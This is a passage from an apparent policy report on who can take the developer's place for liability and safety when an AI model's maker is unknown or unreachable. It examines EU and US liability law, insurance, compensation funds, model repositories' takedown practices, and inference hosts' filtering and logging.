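| A hospital built the assistant itself and used it to treat her | The hospital, which counts as the manufacturer |
| The company has gone bankrupt | Its insurer, if it had one, or a national scheme, if there is one |
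| She downloaded the free model and ran it on her own computer | Probably nobody |

The directive would give less help to the victims of a criminal who used a free model to shut down a hospital's computers, since no business supplied the model. If a security flaw made the hospital's own software defective, an injured patient might still claim compensation from the software's manufacturer, even one with no connection to the model. Under the directive, an attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

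In 2022 the European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI, which would have made some negligence claims easier to prove. It withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that the European Parliament's centrist parties split in October over whether to bring them back. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough. Reviving the rules would help victims who know whom to sue.

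### Making the operator stand in

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) deals with a missing developer more directly. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's bill tracker page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed its status as introduced. Like other pending bills, it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

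The bill would let victims sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product, and would make the developer strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect. "Design" includes testing, fine-tuning and choosing the training data. The bill has no exemption for free software. It defines "person" to include unincorporated associations, so a victim might be able to sue a training network as a developer.

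A "deployer" is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others. Normally a deployer is liable only for substantially modifying the system or deliberately misusing it. But if the developer is beyond the court's reach, is bankrupt or can't be made to pay for some other reason, the court may hold the deployer liable for whatever the developer would have owed. A deployer who pays can seek the money back from the developer, but this right is of little use if nobody can find the developer. If a solvent developer is already in court, the judge must release a deployer who did nothing wrong.

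In the medical example, the Lyon company might count as a developer because it altered the model. Under the American bill, a hospital that bought the assistant could be dismissed from the case while that company was solvent, but might have to pay if the company went bankrupt. The EU directive would not normally make a hospital pay if it had only bought the product. The American bill also covers financial and reputational harm, which the directive leaves to other laws.

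The deployer would be held responsible for decisions it could not have made. A victim who alleges careless design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the data filter that O'Brien and colleagues built would be an obvious example, but only the people who trained the model could have applied it. Holding the deployer liable is easier to defend if it could have chosen a model with a known developer, and harder if the deployer is an individual running a model at home. Such a person also fits the bill's definition of a deployer, but probably lacks both the expertise to test the model and the money to compensate a victim.

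Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before making a system available there. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a developer that failed to do so, but an anonymous developer who had already published the weights would have little reason to comply.

### People with too little to lose

Liability only encourages people to be careful if they expect to pay. Economists call a defendant who can't pay in full "judgment-proof", and Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in 1986. Someone can't lose more than they own, so they treat a €10 million accident as if it cost only what they have. Their expected payment is

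q × P × min(L, y)

where P is the probability of an accident, L the harm, y the person's assets and q the chance that the victim finds them and wins.

Suppose two founders own €1 million between them, and an accident with their model would do €10 million of damage. They could run a safety test, which would take spare time they value at €15,000. The test would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, so it is worth 1% of €10 million, or €100,000, to society. If the founders are strictly liable and certain to be caught, they can still lose only the €1 million they own. The test therefore saves them 1% of €1 million, or €10,000, and they skip it because they value their time more.

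Under a negligence rule, they would run the test if it amounted to reasonable care, because they would then owe nothing after an accident. That would save them their full expected liability of €20,000 (2% of €1 million). The reply *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability gives the stronger incentive when precautions require money instead of effort.

Anonymity lowers q, the chance of being caught, rather than y, the founders' wealth. If the founders had only a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, the test would save them €1,000 under the negligence rule, and they would skip it. Making them richer would help if the problem were too little wealth, but it would not help if nobody could identify them.

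### What compulsory insurance would change

A government could require anyone who engages in a risky activity to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance, as most countries require drivers to be insured. Without such a rule, people with few assets have little reason to insure themselves fully, since part of the premium would cover losses they could never have paid.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that these requirements can lead people to take more care, but may also keep people with little money out of worthwhile activities. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care when the insurer can observe how careful customers are, but it weakens the incentive to take care when the insurer can't, because careful and careless customers then pay the same premium.

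An insurer could test the Lyon company's assistant on drug combinations, ask for the company's records and charge more if they were poor. It could not inspect the original model's training data, so it might raise the premium for any product based on a model of unknown origin. That would push businesses towards models with known developers.

An insurance requirement would put much less pressure on the people who trained the model than on businesses that sell products using it. A law won't make an anonymous group buy insurance, and someone who lends a graphics card for a week would probably leave the project rather than pay for a policy. Requiring every contributor to insure would mostly exclude students and volunteers. Insuring the businesses seems far more practical, though a flaw in one popular model could injure customers of many companies, and insurers are wary of risks that produce many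 claims at the same time.

### Funds for harm with no known culprit

Industry funds can pay even when nobody finds the person responsible. Three existing arrangements show different ways to do it:

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the money covers | When the culprit is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National motor guarantee funds in the EU | Usually motor insurers, and so drivers | Injuries from uninsured or unidentified vehicles | The fund pays the victim of a hit-and-run |
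| The 1992 oil pollution fund, an international body | Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea | Clean-up and economic losses from tanker spills | The fund can pay if the victim shows that the oil came from a tanker, even an unknown one |
| The US Superfund | Polluters where possible, then taxes on chemicals and oil and general revenue | Cleaning up hazardous waste sites | The government pays for the clean-up |

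The oil spill compensation fund is the closest precedent for AI. Tanker owners are strictly liable up to a limit, and the owner of any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must have insurance. The fund pays when the owner's compensation does not cover the damage or when nobody can identify the ship. An AI fund could work the same way, with a levy on companies that sell AI services. The victim would have to prove that an AI model caused the harm, but not which model or who made it.

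Proving that a model caused the harm would often be difficult. Tar on a beach is physical evidence that chemists can compare with samples of oil. After a cyberattack, investigators may find no trace of the model that helped write the malicious code, and the attacker might have succeeded without it. The medical assistant would be a much easier case for a fund, because the patient has a record of the conversation.

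A levy based on revenue would not make anyone more careful, since a company that tested its models thoroughly would pay the same rate as one that did no testing, and makers of anonymous models would pay nothing. Companies that keep their weights private would object that they were paying for accidents involving free models that compete with theirs. That objection is reasonable, although oil importers also pay for spills from ships they never hired. Charging more for products built on untested models would restore some of the incentive to be careful, but it would require more administration.

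Superfund shows the risk of relying on a levy. Congress created it in 1980 and funded it partly through special taxes on the oil and chemical industries, but those taxes expired at the end of 1995. The fund ran down, and general taxpayers covered most of the cost until Congress restored the taxes in 2021 and 2022. In many cases, the government can also recover the whole cost of a clean-up from one solvent polluter, so the fund is a last resort. An AI fund would similarly need the right to recover its money from a model's maker if the maker were later found.

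Superfund pays to remove hazards such as leaking barrels, even if nobody knows who buried them, but it does not compensate people for illness. An AI fund could compensate the patient with kidney damage, but the model would remain unchanged, and every copy could give the next patient the same answer.

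## Can model repositories stand in for the developer?

Repositories can take over a small part of the developer's work, mostly when a model is released. They can find out who is uploading a model, ask for test results and take the files down if the model proves dangerous. But they can't change what a model learned in training or recall copies that people have already downloaded. European and American law generally don't require them to examine models before publication. In the best-documented cases, they acted after complaints or under pressure from payment companies.

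### From upload to copy

Hugging Face, the largest public repository, held 1.86 million models at the time of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports more than 2.9 million by July 2026, so the site had been gaining roughly 3,000 a day.

A model typically reaches the public in five steps:

1. Someone opens an account and uploads the weights, along with smaller files that software needs to run the model. The account name can be a handle, like the dendriteholdings account that published Teutonic-I.
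2. The uploader writes a model card, a page that is supposed to tell users about the model's limitations and biases. Many cards are thin. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, of which 14% disclosed their training data and 18% reported anything about bias.
3. The uploader chooses a licence, which may forbid certain uses. Only 32% of the models in the same analysis had one. A licence also needs an owner to enforce it, and a model with no identifiable developer may not have one.
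4. The uploader decides whether to gate the model, which means that people have to request access. Meta's *Hugging Face* page tells applicants for its models to give their details, accept a licence and wait up to a few days for approval.
5. Other people download the model, alter it or compress it to run on a home computer, and upload the result under their own accounts.

The uploader makes nearly all of these decisions. Hugging Face, for instance, provides the gate, but the uploader chooses whether to switch it on. If a model came from a training run without a coordinator, the uploader might be someone who had no part in the training.

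A repository could demand more:

| Measure | Developer's job it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the uploader's identity | Answering to regulators | The uploader may know nothing about the training |
| Require a test report | Testing for dangerous abilities | Somebody has to run the tests, and an uploader could invent the results |
| Scan the files | Handling incidents, by blocking models already removed | A scan can find malicious code and exact copies, but not dangerous knowledge |
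| Restrict downloads | Securing the weights | Anyone with approval can pass on a copy |
| Remove the model | Handling incidents | Existing copies keep working |

Identity checks would help most with an anonymous release, because they could lead an investigator to the developer. If a model never had a coordinator, the checks would identify a witness who could say where the files came from.

A test report is more useful if it comes from an independent laboratory and includes the file's fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Anyone can then confirm that the laboratory tested the same file the repository offers. Fingerprints also let a repository block exact copies of a file it has removed. They don't work on altered copies, because changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint, and compressing a model changes nearly all of its weights.

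None of these measures replaces the choice of training data or the training to refuse, since both normally happen before the upload.

### Removing a model after a thousand downloads

The best-known early removal happened in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had trained an existing open model on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, and published it as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face first stopped visitors from trying the model in a browser. It then blocked all downloads, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan*, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times.

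Part of the argument took place in the public discussion on Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* page. Critics wanted a system like the one for sensitive medical data, in which researchers register, describe their project and sign an agreement. Kilcher asked them to name one concrete harm that older models, or "a simple database of swear words", could not also cause. The question was fair, and a repository that wants to restrict a model needs a way to answer it. Hugging Face called the case unprecedented and tried to design researcher-only access.

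Hugging Face did not need Kilcher's consent to block the downloads, and it could have blocked them just as easily if nobody had known who he was, which is the strength of control at the release point. The company's later principles are harder to apply to a model with no identifiable developer. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers had handled it and how people had used it. For a model whose developer is unknown, it may be able to judge only how people have used it.

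Hugging Face also lets users report problems without relying on the developer. According to its *Moderation* page, reporting a repository for an ethical or legal issue opens a public discussion. That works for a missing licence or a broken file, but it is a poor way to report that a model gives good advice on making a pathogen, because the discussion would tell everyone else where to find the model.

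Hugging Face requires uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child sexual abuse material or support for terrorism, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* summary. An anonymous uploader who ignores this rule risks losing only an account.

Outsiders have also asked for removals. Hugging Face's *Takedown notices* page lists a notice from Meta about LLaMA, dated 6 March 2023, just after the model's weights leaked. Other senders include The New York Times and The Pokémon Company. These organisations have property to protect, but when copies of an unowned model spread, there is no owner to object.

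Hugging Face's choices have not always looked consistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company took down models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice but kept similar ones of President Biden. A co-founder said of one removal that models made for "political purposes" broke the terms of some underlying software. Hugging Face was inaccessible in China at the time, so readers could easily suspect another motive.

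### What happened when Civitai banned models of real people

Civitai is a repository for image and video models. Many of its files are adapters, small add-ons that teach an image model a particular style or face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 model variants made to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. In a closer analysis of 2,000 variants, 96% depicted women, and many carried labels suggesting sexual use, though Civitai's terms forbade such use for real people.

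The rules had little effect until money was at stake. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai lost its card payment processor in May 2025. That month, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation. A competitor, Tensor.Art, announced similar restrictions for the same commercial reason.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the files, and users organised to save them. They moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. When Transformer later asked about them for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face said its staff were always looking for content that broke its guidelines and invited people to report more. It had not banned the most active uploaders by the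 time the article appeared.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 adapters of real people on Civitai, so only about one in seven turned up on Hugging Face. The ban seems to have made most of them harder to find, although nobody counted how many went elsewhere. But it took only a few volunteers to preserve thousands of models, and they would presumably work harder to save a single powerful language model.

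### Three accounts, half the copies

Language models with their safeguards removed show the same problem. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such original models and 8,164 compressed copies of them on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. That is about 2.4 copies per original, usually under somebody else's account, and removing an original left its copies in place. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The totals are approximate because a language model categorized the uploads and no person checked its work.

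Three accounts were responsible for 52% of the copies, so a repository could start with those accounts to slow the spread. One has already gone from the site, along with its 936 copies, though 10a Labs says that further copies of its files survive elsewhere. Other people could also take over the work of compressing models, which takes far less skill and computing power than training them.

A repository can at least look for the relatives of a model it removes. Uploaders often state which model theirs came from, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* used these records to draw family trees of the models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could use the same trees to remove a whole family. 10a Labs could not determine the origin of the underlying model for 6.3% of the uploads it studied, so the records are incomplete but useful. They would become less useful if uploaders started hiding a model's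 origin to avoid removal.

Hugging Face also runs some models itself, through browser demonstrations called Spaces. Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the research group AI Forensics, examined the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video and found that only 3% checked the results for sexual content. In a letter of 30 July published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan then asked the company what review a Space went through before publication and how many it had removed. Hugging Face had reportedly said it could not technically filter requests across the whole site.

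### Notice and action in Europe

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores other people's files isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or block access. Governments can't require it to monitor everything it stores.

The Act also requires every host to accept electronic notices of allegedly illegal content. A notice should give the content's exact location, explain why it is illegal and normally name the sender. If a careful host could tell from the notice that the content is illegal, without detailed legal analysis, the law treats the host as knowing about it. A host that removes something generally has to tell the uploader why.

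This procedure would work for a model with no developer, because neither the sender nor the host has to find whoever made it. A dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal, though. The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks the law in itself or through its connection with an activity, such as the sale of a banned product. A lawyer could argue that a model is illegal content if its provider skipped the tests the AI Act requires. But if the model has no provider, nobody had a duty to run those tests, and it is harder to say which law the upload broke.

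A notice about a model built to undress people in photographs would have a firmer basis because of the EU's new ban. But the ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights may not count as one until somebody builds it into a system. No court appears to have decided how these rules apply to weights.

### Section 230 and the hospital's patient

American law protects hosts more strongly than European law does. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. An American host generally keeps this protection after a complaint, unlike a European one. The section also protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material, so a repository can remove some uploads without becoming liable for everything it leaves up. Section 230 doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

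Weights that a stranger uploads look like information from somebody else, but this too is untested. A plaintiff might argue that a model is a defective product, so the claim isn't about publishing. Some courts have let similar claims about the design of apps go ahead. A repository is in a stronger position than those apps' makers because it didn't design the model.

Suppose the patient injured in the hospital attack sues the repository where the criminal found the model. If Section 230 didn't end the case, the patient would probably have to prove either carelessness or deliberate help. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) makes deliberate help difficult to prove. The family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the Islamic State, which had used their services to recruit. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It drew on *Halberstam v. Welch*,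 the case of the burglar's bookkeeper, and found that the companies had offered the same services to everyone and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

A repository also treats all its visitors alike, so it could rely on the same reasoning. But the justices left open the possibility that a business could aid an attack by selling a terrorist group sufficiently "dangerous wares". A repository that kept offering a model after a credible test showed the model could help people make biological weapons would come closer to that exception than a social network does. The ruling interpreted an anti-terrorism statute, so it might not govern the patient's claim under state law.

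*Cox v. Sony* (2026) supports a similar conclusion for copyright. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music, and on 25 March the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains that a company is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service for that purpose. The record companies had to show that Cox had encouraged the piracy or sold a service tailored to it. They could show neither, because internet access has substantial lawful uses.

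By that test, a general repository faces little risk of liability when a user uploads a model that infringes copyright, though a site that specialised in copying one artist's work might face more. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but argued that other kinds of secondary liability should remain available. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* suggests that the ruling could affect generative AI services. However, the ruling concerned only copyright, and a claim that a repository had carelessly spread a dangerous model would raise different questions.

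The ruling removes one reason for repositories to police uploads, but there are good arguments for the ruling. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, says it processes hundreds of copyright removals a month and also receives thousands of automated, incomplete or inaccurate notices. If knowing about a complaint were enough to make GitHub liable, it would have a strong reason to remove lawful projects as well. Model repositories would have the same reason to remove lawful models, and complaints about models would be even harder to check, since nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at its weights.

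### Should there be a gate before release?

Repositories currently publish models and respond to problems afterwards. Lawmakers could instead require them to hold certain models back until somebody has tested them. If Hugging Face had held GPT-4chan for a week, it could have decided what to do about the model before a thousand people had a copy.

Holding repositories accountable is practical because the market is concentrated. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos to a few models, whose variants spread largely through a few platforms. Regulators would have to supervise only a handful of companies with offices and bank accounts, and those companies see every upload before the public does.

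Convenience also matters to people who use models, so a gate could have some effect even if determined people got around it. 10a Labs found that the number of applications built on models without safeguards grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. The growth began before the surge in new models and coincided with easier ways to install existing ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that many people use whatever is easy to get.

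The most obvious objection to a gate is that people can get copies elsewhere. A gate could not have kept Covenant-72B secret, since every contributor already had a copy. Removing a model from a repository does not remove peer-to-peer copies, and a repository in another country could publish what Hugging Face refused. A gate is therefore a weak defence against a skilled group that already knows what it wants. It would be more effective against people who would never look beyond the first site they found, and it would give hospitals and power companies some time to prepare.

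The cost of testing depends on which models have to be tested. Suppose a good test for dangerous abilities costs $5,000. Testing all of the roughly 3,000 models that Hugging Face gains each day would cost $15 million a day, which is impractical. Testing 200 of the most capable new models each year would cost $1 million, which a government or an industry levy could easily cover. Variants would need less attention if the testers had already tried retraining the original model. Someone would still have to pick the 200, and a repository's staff can see how large a model is but not how much computing power was used to train it.

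The worry about private companies acting as licensors is harder to answer. Civitai's payment processor changed what people could publish on the site, with no vote, hearing or appeal, and Hugging Face's treatment of the Xi and Biden models shows how arbitrary such decisions can look. Most people would be glad to see Civitai's sexual deepfakes go, but the same pressure could be used against a model that offends a government or embarrasses a large customer. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by defining the tests themselves, requiring repositories to publish their reasons and letting uploaders appeal to an independent body. Repositories would then apply a public rule that officials would have to defend.

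Small open projects would bear more of the burden than large companies. A university group can't wait months for approval as easily as Meta can, and some volunteers have good reasons to stay anonymous. A test before every upload would also make it much more expensive to publish intermediate versions during training, as Covenant AI did. An exemption for models well below the frontier would spare nearly all of these projects, including every shared training run so far. A public laboratory could test the few remaining models for free and meet a fixed deadline, after which the repository could publish.

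A repository can also check or remove only models that are uploaded to it, and the network that Long proposed would never publish a complete model.

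## Can the companies that run the model stand in for the developer?

Companies that run a model for other people can take over much of the developer's work once the model is in use. They can refuse dangerous requests, cut off users and report incidents without knowing who made the model. But they can't change what it learned in pretraining, and they can't see what people do with copies on their own machines. Their control is strongest over very large models, which few people can run at home.

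### From the app to the chips

A question typed into a health app built on an open-weight model may pass through four companies. The app's maker may send it to an aggregator, which gives access to many models through a single connection. The aggregator forwards it to an inference host, which runs the model, possibly on machines rented from a cloud company. OpenRouter, a large aggregator, advertises more than 500 models, 80 hosts and 10 million users.

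| Company | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | The user's account and the whole conversation | A request, an answer or a user |
| Aggregator | Its customer's account and the text passing through | A customer, a model or a host |
| Inference host | The text, but perhaps only the name of the company that sent it | A request, an answer, a customer or the model itself |
| Cloud company | Who pays, how many chips they use and how much data moves, but not usually the text | The rented machines and everything running on them |

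A company further along the chain may know less about the user. The search company DuckDuckGo offers a chat service that uses other companies' models. According to DuckDuckGo's *Do any of these providers see my prompts?*, the service removes users' internet addresses and other identifying details, so every question appears to come from DuckDuckGo. A host that received a request for help with a nerve agent through such a service could refuse it but could not tell who had sent it.

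One of the hosts, Tinfoil, can't see the requests either because, as DuckDuckGo explains, it processes them in a sealed part of the hardware. An automatic filter could still run there, but nobody at Tinfoil could review a suspicious conversation afterwards.

Even a company that can see a user's account may not know who the user is. OpenRouter lets people sign up with a Google or GitHub account or a MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet, and none of these has to include a legal name. Someone OpenRouter bans could sign up again with a new wallet.

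### Which models need a host

Whether people need a host depends mainly on memory, because a processor has to keep the weights close at hand to run the model at a useful speed. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is

memory = N × b / 8

where N is the number of weights in billions and b is the number of bits per weight. A trillion weights at 8 bits take up 1,000 GB. Data-centre processors often have 80 GB each, and 1,000 / 80 = 12.5, so the model needs at least thirteen. A model with 72 billion weights at 4 bits takes up only 36 GB and fits on one 48 GB workstation card. Both figures are minimums, since the conversation also takes up memory.

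A criminal could rent the thirteen processors instead of buying them, for $26 an hour at $2 each. The cloud company would then be a point of control, though it would normally see only a customer paying for some machines. The smaller model can run without any company's help.

Speed also matters. To write each text token, the processor has to read all the weights the model uses for it. A card that reads 900 GB a second can read 36 GB of weights at most 25 times a second, so it can write at most 25 tokens a second in a single conversation. That is fast enough for one reader, but a service with millions of users needs a data centre. The Chinese company Z.ai reportedly used more than 100,000 chips to run one popular model in August 2026 (All About Industries, *Zhipu is running a new AI model*).

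Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't spread its abilities on a large scale, because most people can't afford the hardware for large-scale use. This holds for crimes that need heavy use of the model, such as running thousands of hacking agents at once, but it is much less reassuring about someone who needs only a few good answers about a pathogen.

Smaller models weaken the control because they can run on fewer processors. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion weights, while the company's earlier GLM-5.2 had 744 billion. At 8 bits per weight, that reduces the minimum from ten 80 GB processors to four. The smaller model is still capable. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reported that a developer who ran it on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, found it roughly level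 with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cheaper hardware would have the same effect. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos recently listed complete machines for running models privately, the cheapest of which was Nvidia's DGX Spark at $6,950. It has 128 GB of memory, enough to hold a 72-billion-weight model even at 8 bits per weight, though the model would run slowly. If developers could halve the memory needed for a given level of ability every year, a model with abilities that take 1,000 GB today would need 125 GB in three years and would barely fit on this machine. Hosts would keep losing control of older abilities, though they would still control the largest new models.

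### Filters, logs and privacy

A host can filter both the requests sent to the model and the answers it produces. A small classifier refuses requests that look dangerous, and a second classifier checks the model's answers before the user sees them. OpenRouter already screens requests for child sexual abuse material, including requests from customers who have asked for nothing to be stored. It may keep suspected material for human review and report it.

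Filters are better at refusing requests than at identifying criminals. Suppose a host handles 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. Its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would stop nine dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged requests would be dangerous. Refusing them all might be acceptable, but banning all those users or reporting them to the police would not be. Someone would have to review the flagged requests first, which requires the host to keep their text.

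Hosts that keep the text also risk leaking it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos put decoys in two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys, so the researchers could tell which prompt an intruder had read. According to anoni.net, at least three hosts showed signs of leaking customers' data, and none of them had known. The stolen prompts included some that the researchers had marked for zero data retention, a setting under which a host should not routinely store a conversation after answering.

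The researchers also looked at a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller. Some sellers seemed to be individuals on home internet connections who read customers' prompts and tried the fake keys. A law that made hosts responsible for safety would have to deal with people like these as well as established companies.

OpenRouter responded by removing three hosts and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Each endpoint is one host's connection to a particular model. OpenRouter plans to adapt the researchers' method to keep testing hosts itself. An aggregator could likewise remove a host that ran a dangerous model without filters.

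It would have less commercial reason to do so, however. Customers want privacy, but few would pay a host to refuse their own requests. By default, OpenRouter also sends more traffic to hosts that are fast, reliable and cheap. A filter adds cost and delay, so a host that used one could lose business to a host that didn't, unless all hosts were required to filter.

Safety and privacy conflict most directly after an accident, because a host that stores nothing cannot show investigators what the model told a patient. A host could reasonably compromise by keeping only flagged conversations, for a limited time, with strict rules about who may read them. But if no filter flagged the bad advice, the patient's own copy might still be the only record of it.

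### The week nobody knew who made Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, OpenRouter listed a free model called Ox Alpha. According to OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha*, a third party had developed the model, was running it and had chosen to remain anonymous during the preview. OpenRouter said its own role was to route requests. The model was also available through the programming tool OpenCode, whose makers said the unnamed company had capacity for 100 trillion text tokens a day, according to Constantin (2026) in *A free AI model is winning over developers*.

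Outsiders tried to work out who had made the model. A programmer known as unclecode sent it nine test requests to reveal details of the software behind it, and six of the results matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3. He warned that a match proved that the models shared infrastructure, not that they were the same model. Others suspected Microsoft or Xiaomi.

The developer's identity mattered to businesses because programmers were sending their employers' code to a company they could not identify. SiliconANGLE pointed out that in January 2025 the US Commerce Department had put Z.ai, under its former name Zhipu AI, on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The terms were also confusing. OpenRouter warned in its listing that the developer kept prompts and answers, while OpenCode promised that its own unnamed host kept nothing.

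Z.ai came forward on 26 August and released the model openly as GLM-5.3-Flash, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 Flash* confirms that it was the same model.

OpenRouter very probably knew the developer's identity all along. Under its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, OpenRouter may withhold a developer's name at the developer's request, and it promises to forbid developers by contract from working out who the users are. It could hardly do either without knowing who the developers were. This version of the agreement dates from 14 September, so it is only indirect evidence of what OpenRouter knew in August, but a court that wanted the name could have asked OpenRouter.

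The agreement is stricter about users than about models. It forbids users to use unnamed models for crime, weapons or malicious code, or to get around safety measures, and OpenRouter can suspend anyone it suspects of doing so. OpenRouter can also remove a model at any time, but the agreement doesn't mention any safety test that a model must pass before OpenRouter offers it.

OpenRouter's ordinary procedure for admitting a host doesn't include one either. The applicant needs an e-mail address at a company domain and a published data policy. After a review, both sides sign a confidentiality agreement and hold a call, and the applicant fills in a security questionnaire. OpenRouter then checks speed and error handling. OpenRouter doesn't say whether anonymous developers go through the same steps.

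Other models besides Ox Alpha have appeared without a named developer. RTHK (2026) reported that Hunter Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March, turned out to be Xiaomi's. OpenRouter's *Stealth* listed another, Crouton Alpha, on 3 November.

These developers were anonymous only to the public, and they ran the models themselves, so they could have corrected or withdrawn them. If a model had no identifiable developer, OpenRouter would have to deal with a host that had only downloaded the weights and could describe its own security but not how the model was trained. OpenRouter could still refuse to list the model unless someone supplied independent test results.

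### Rules for whoever offers the service

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, even if somebody else trained the model. The provider is responsible for what the model produces. If the provider finds illegal content, it must stop the model from producing it, correct the model and tell the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them, restrict them or cut them off, and keep records. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

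As anoni.net notes, Article 11 of the measures forbids companies from unlawfully keeping records that could identify a user or unlawfully passing users' records to others.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, can order services to change or go offline. In June 2025 it said the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and chatbots. A Chinese host would have to comply even if nobody could find the model's developer, which makes this approach attractive in such cases. But the measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values", and a government that can make hosts monitor their users for weapons-related activity can also make them monitor political opinions. The measures don't cover companies that use a model only internally, or people who run one at home.

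The European Union has chosen a narrower target with its December ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. If a firm in Prague downloads an image model from an anonymous account and turns it into a nudification app, the firm is responsible for the app, so the authorities can act against it without finding whoever trained the model. The AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, apply to banned practices. The ban is too new to have an enforcement record.

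A company that supplied the computing power for the app would be a harder case, because it might serve thousands of lawful customers with the same image model. It would probably not be the app's provider, but a warning from a regulator would give it a strong reason to cut the app off.

In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal also covered foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have completed the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still describes it as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

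The government has instead imposed customer checks case by case. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that exporters who want a licence to send certain advanced chips to China must require such checks. These conditions depend on where the chips go, so they don't create a general duty for cloud companies.

Even the proposed rule would have left large gaps. It applied to foreign customers, so it would not have covered an American who rented thirteen processors to run a dangerous model. Identity checks also would not have shown the cloud company what customers did with the machines. They would be most useful after a crime, once investigators knew which machines the criminal had used.

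### Which of the developer's jobs a host can do

Hosts are well placed to monitor use, and a host with the weights can also test a model before offering it. It can choose a version trained to refuse harmful requests, or train one itself, and every customer will get that version. If a fault appears, the host can switch all its customers to a corrected model at once. A repository can't replace copies that people have already downloaded.

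A host can also report incidents, but in the EU and California the duty to report serious incidents involving the largest models usually falls on the developer. A host that only runs someone else's model might therefore stay silent to protect its reputation. Lawmakers could extend the duty to hosts above a certain size without having to decide who developed each model. App makers have a stronger reason to be careful, since in Europe they may have to compensate people injured by a defective product.

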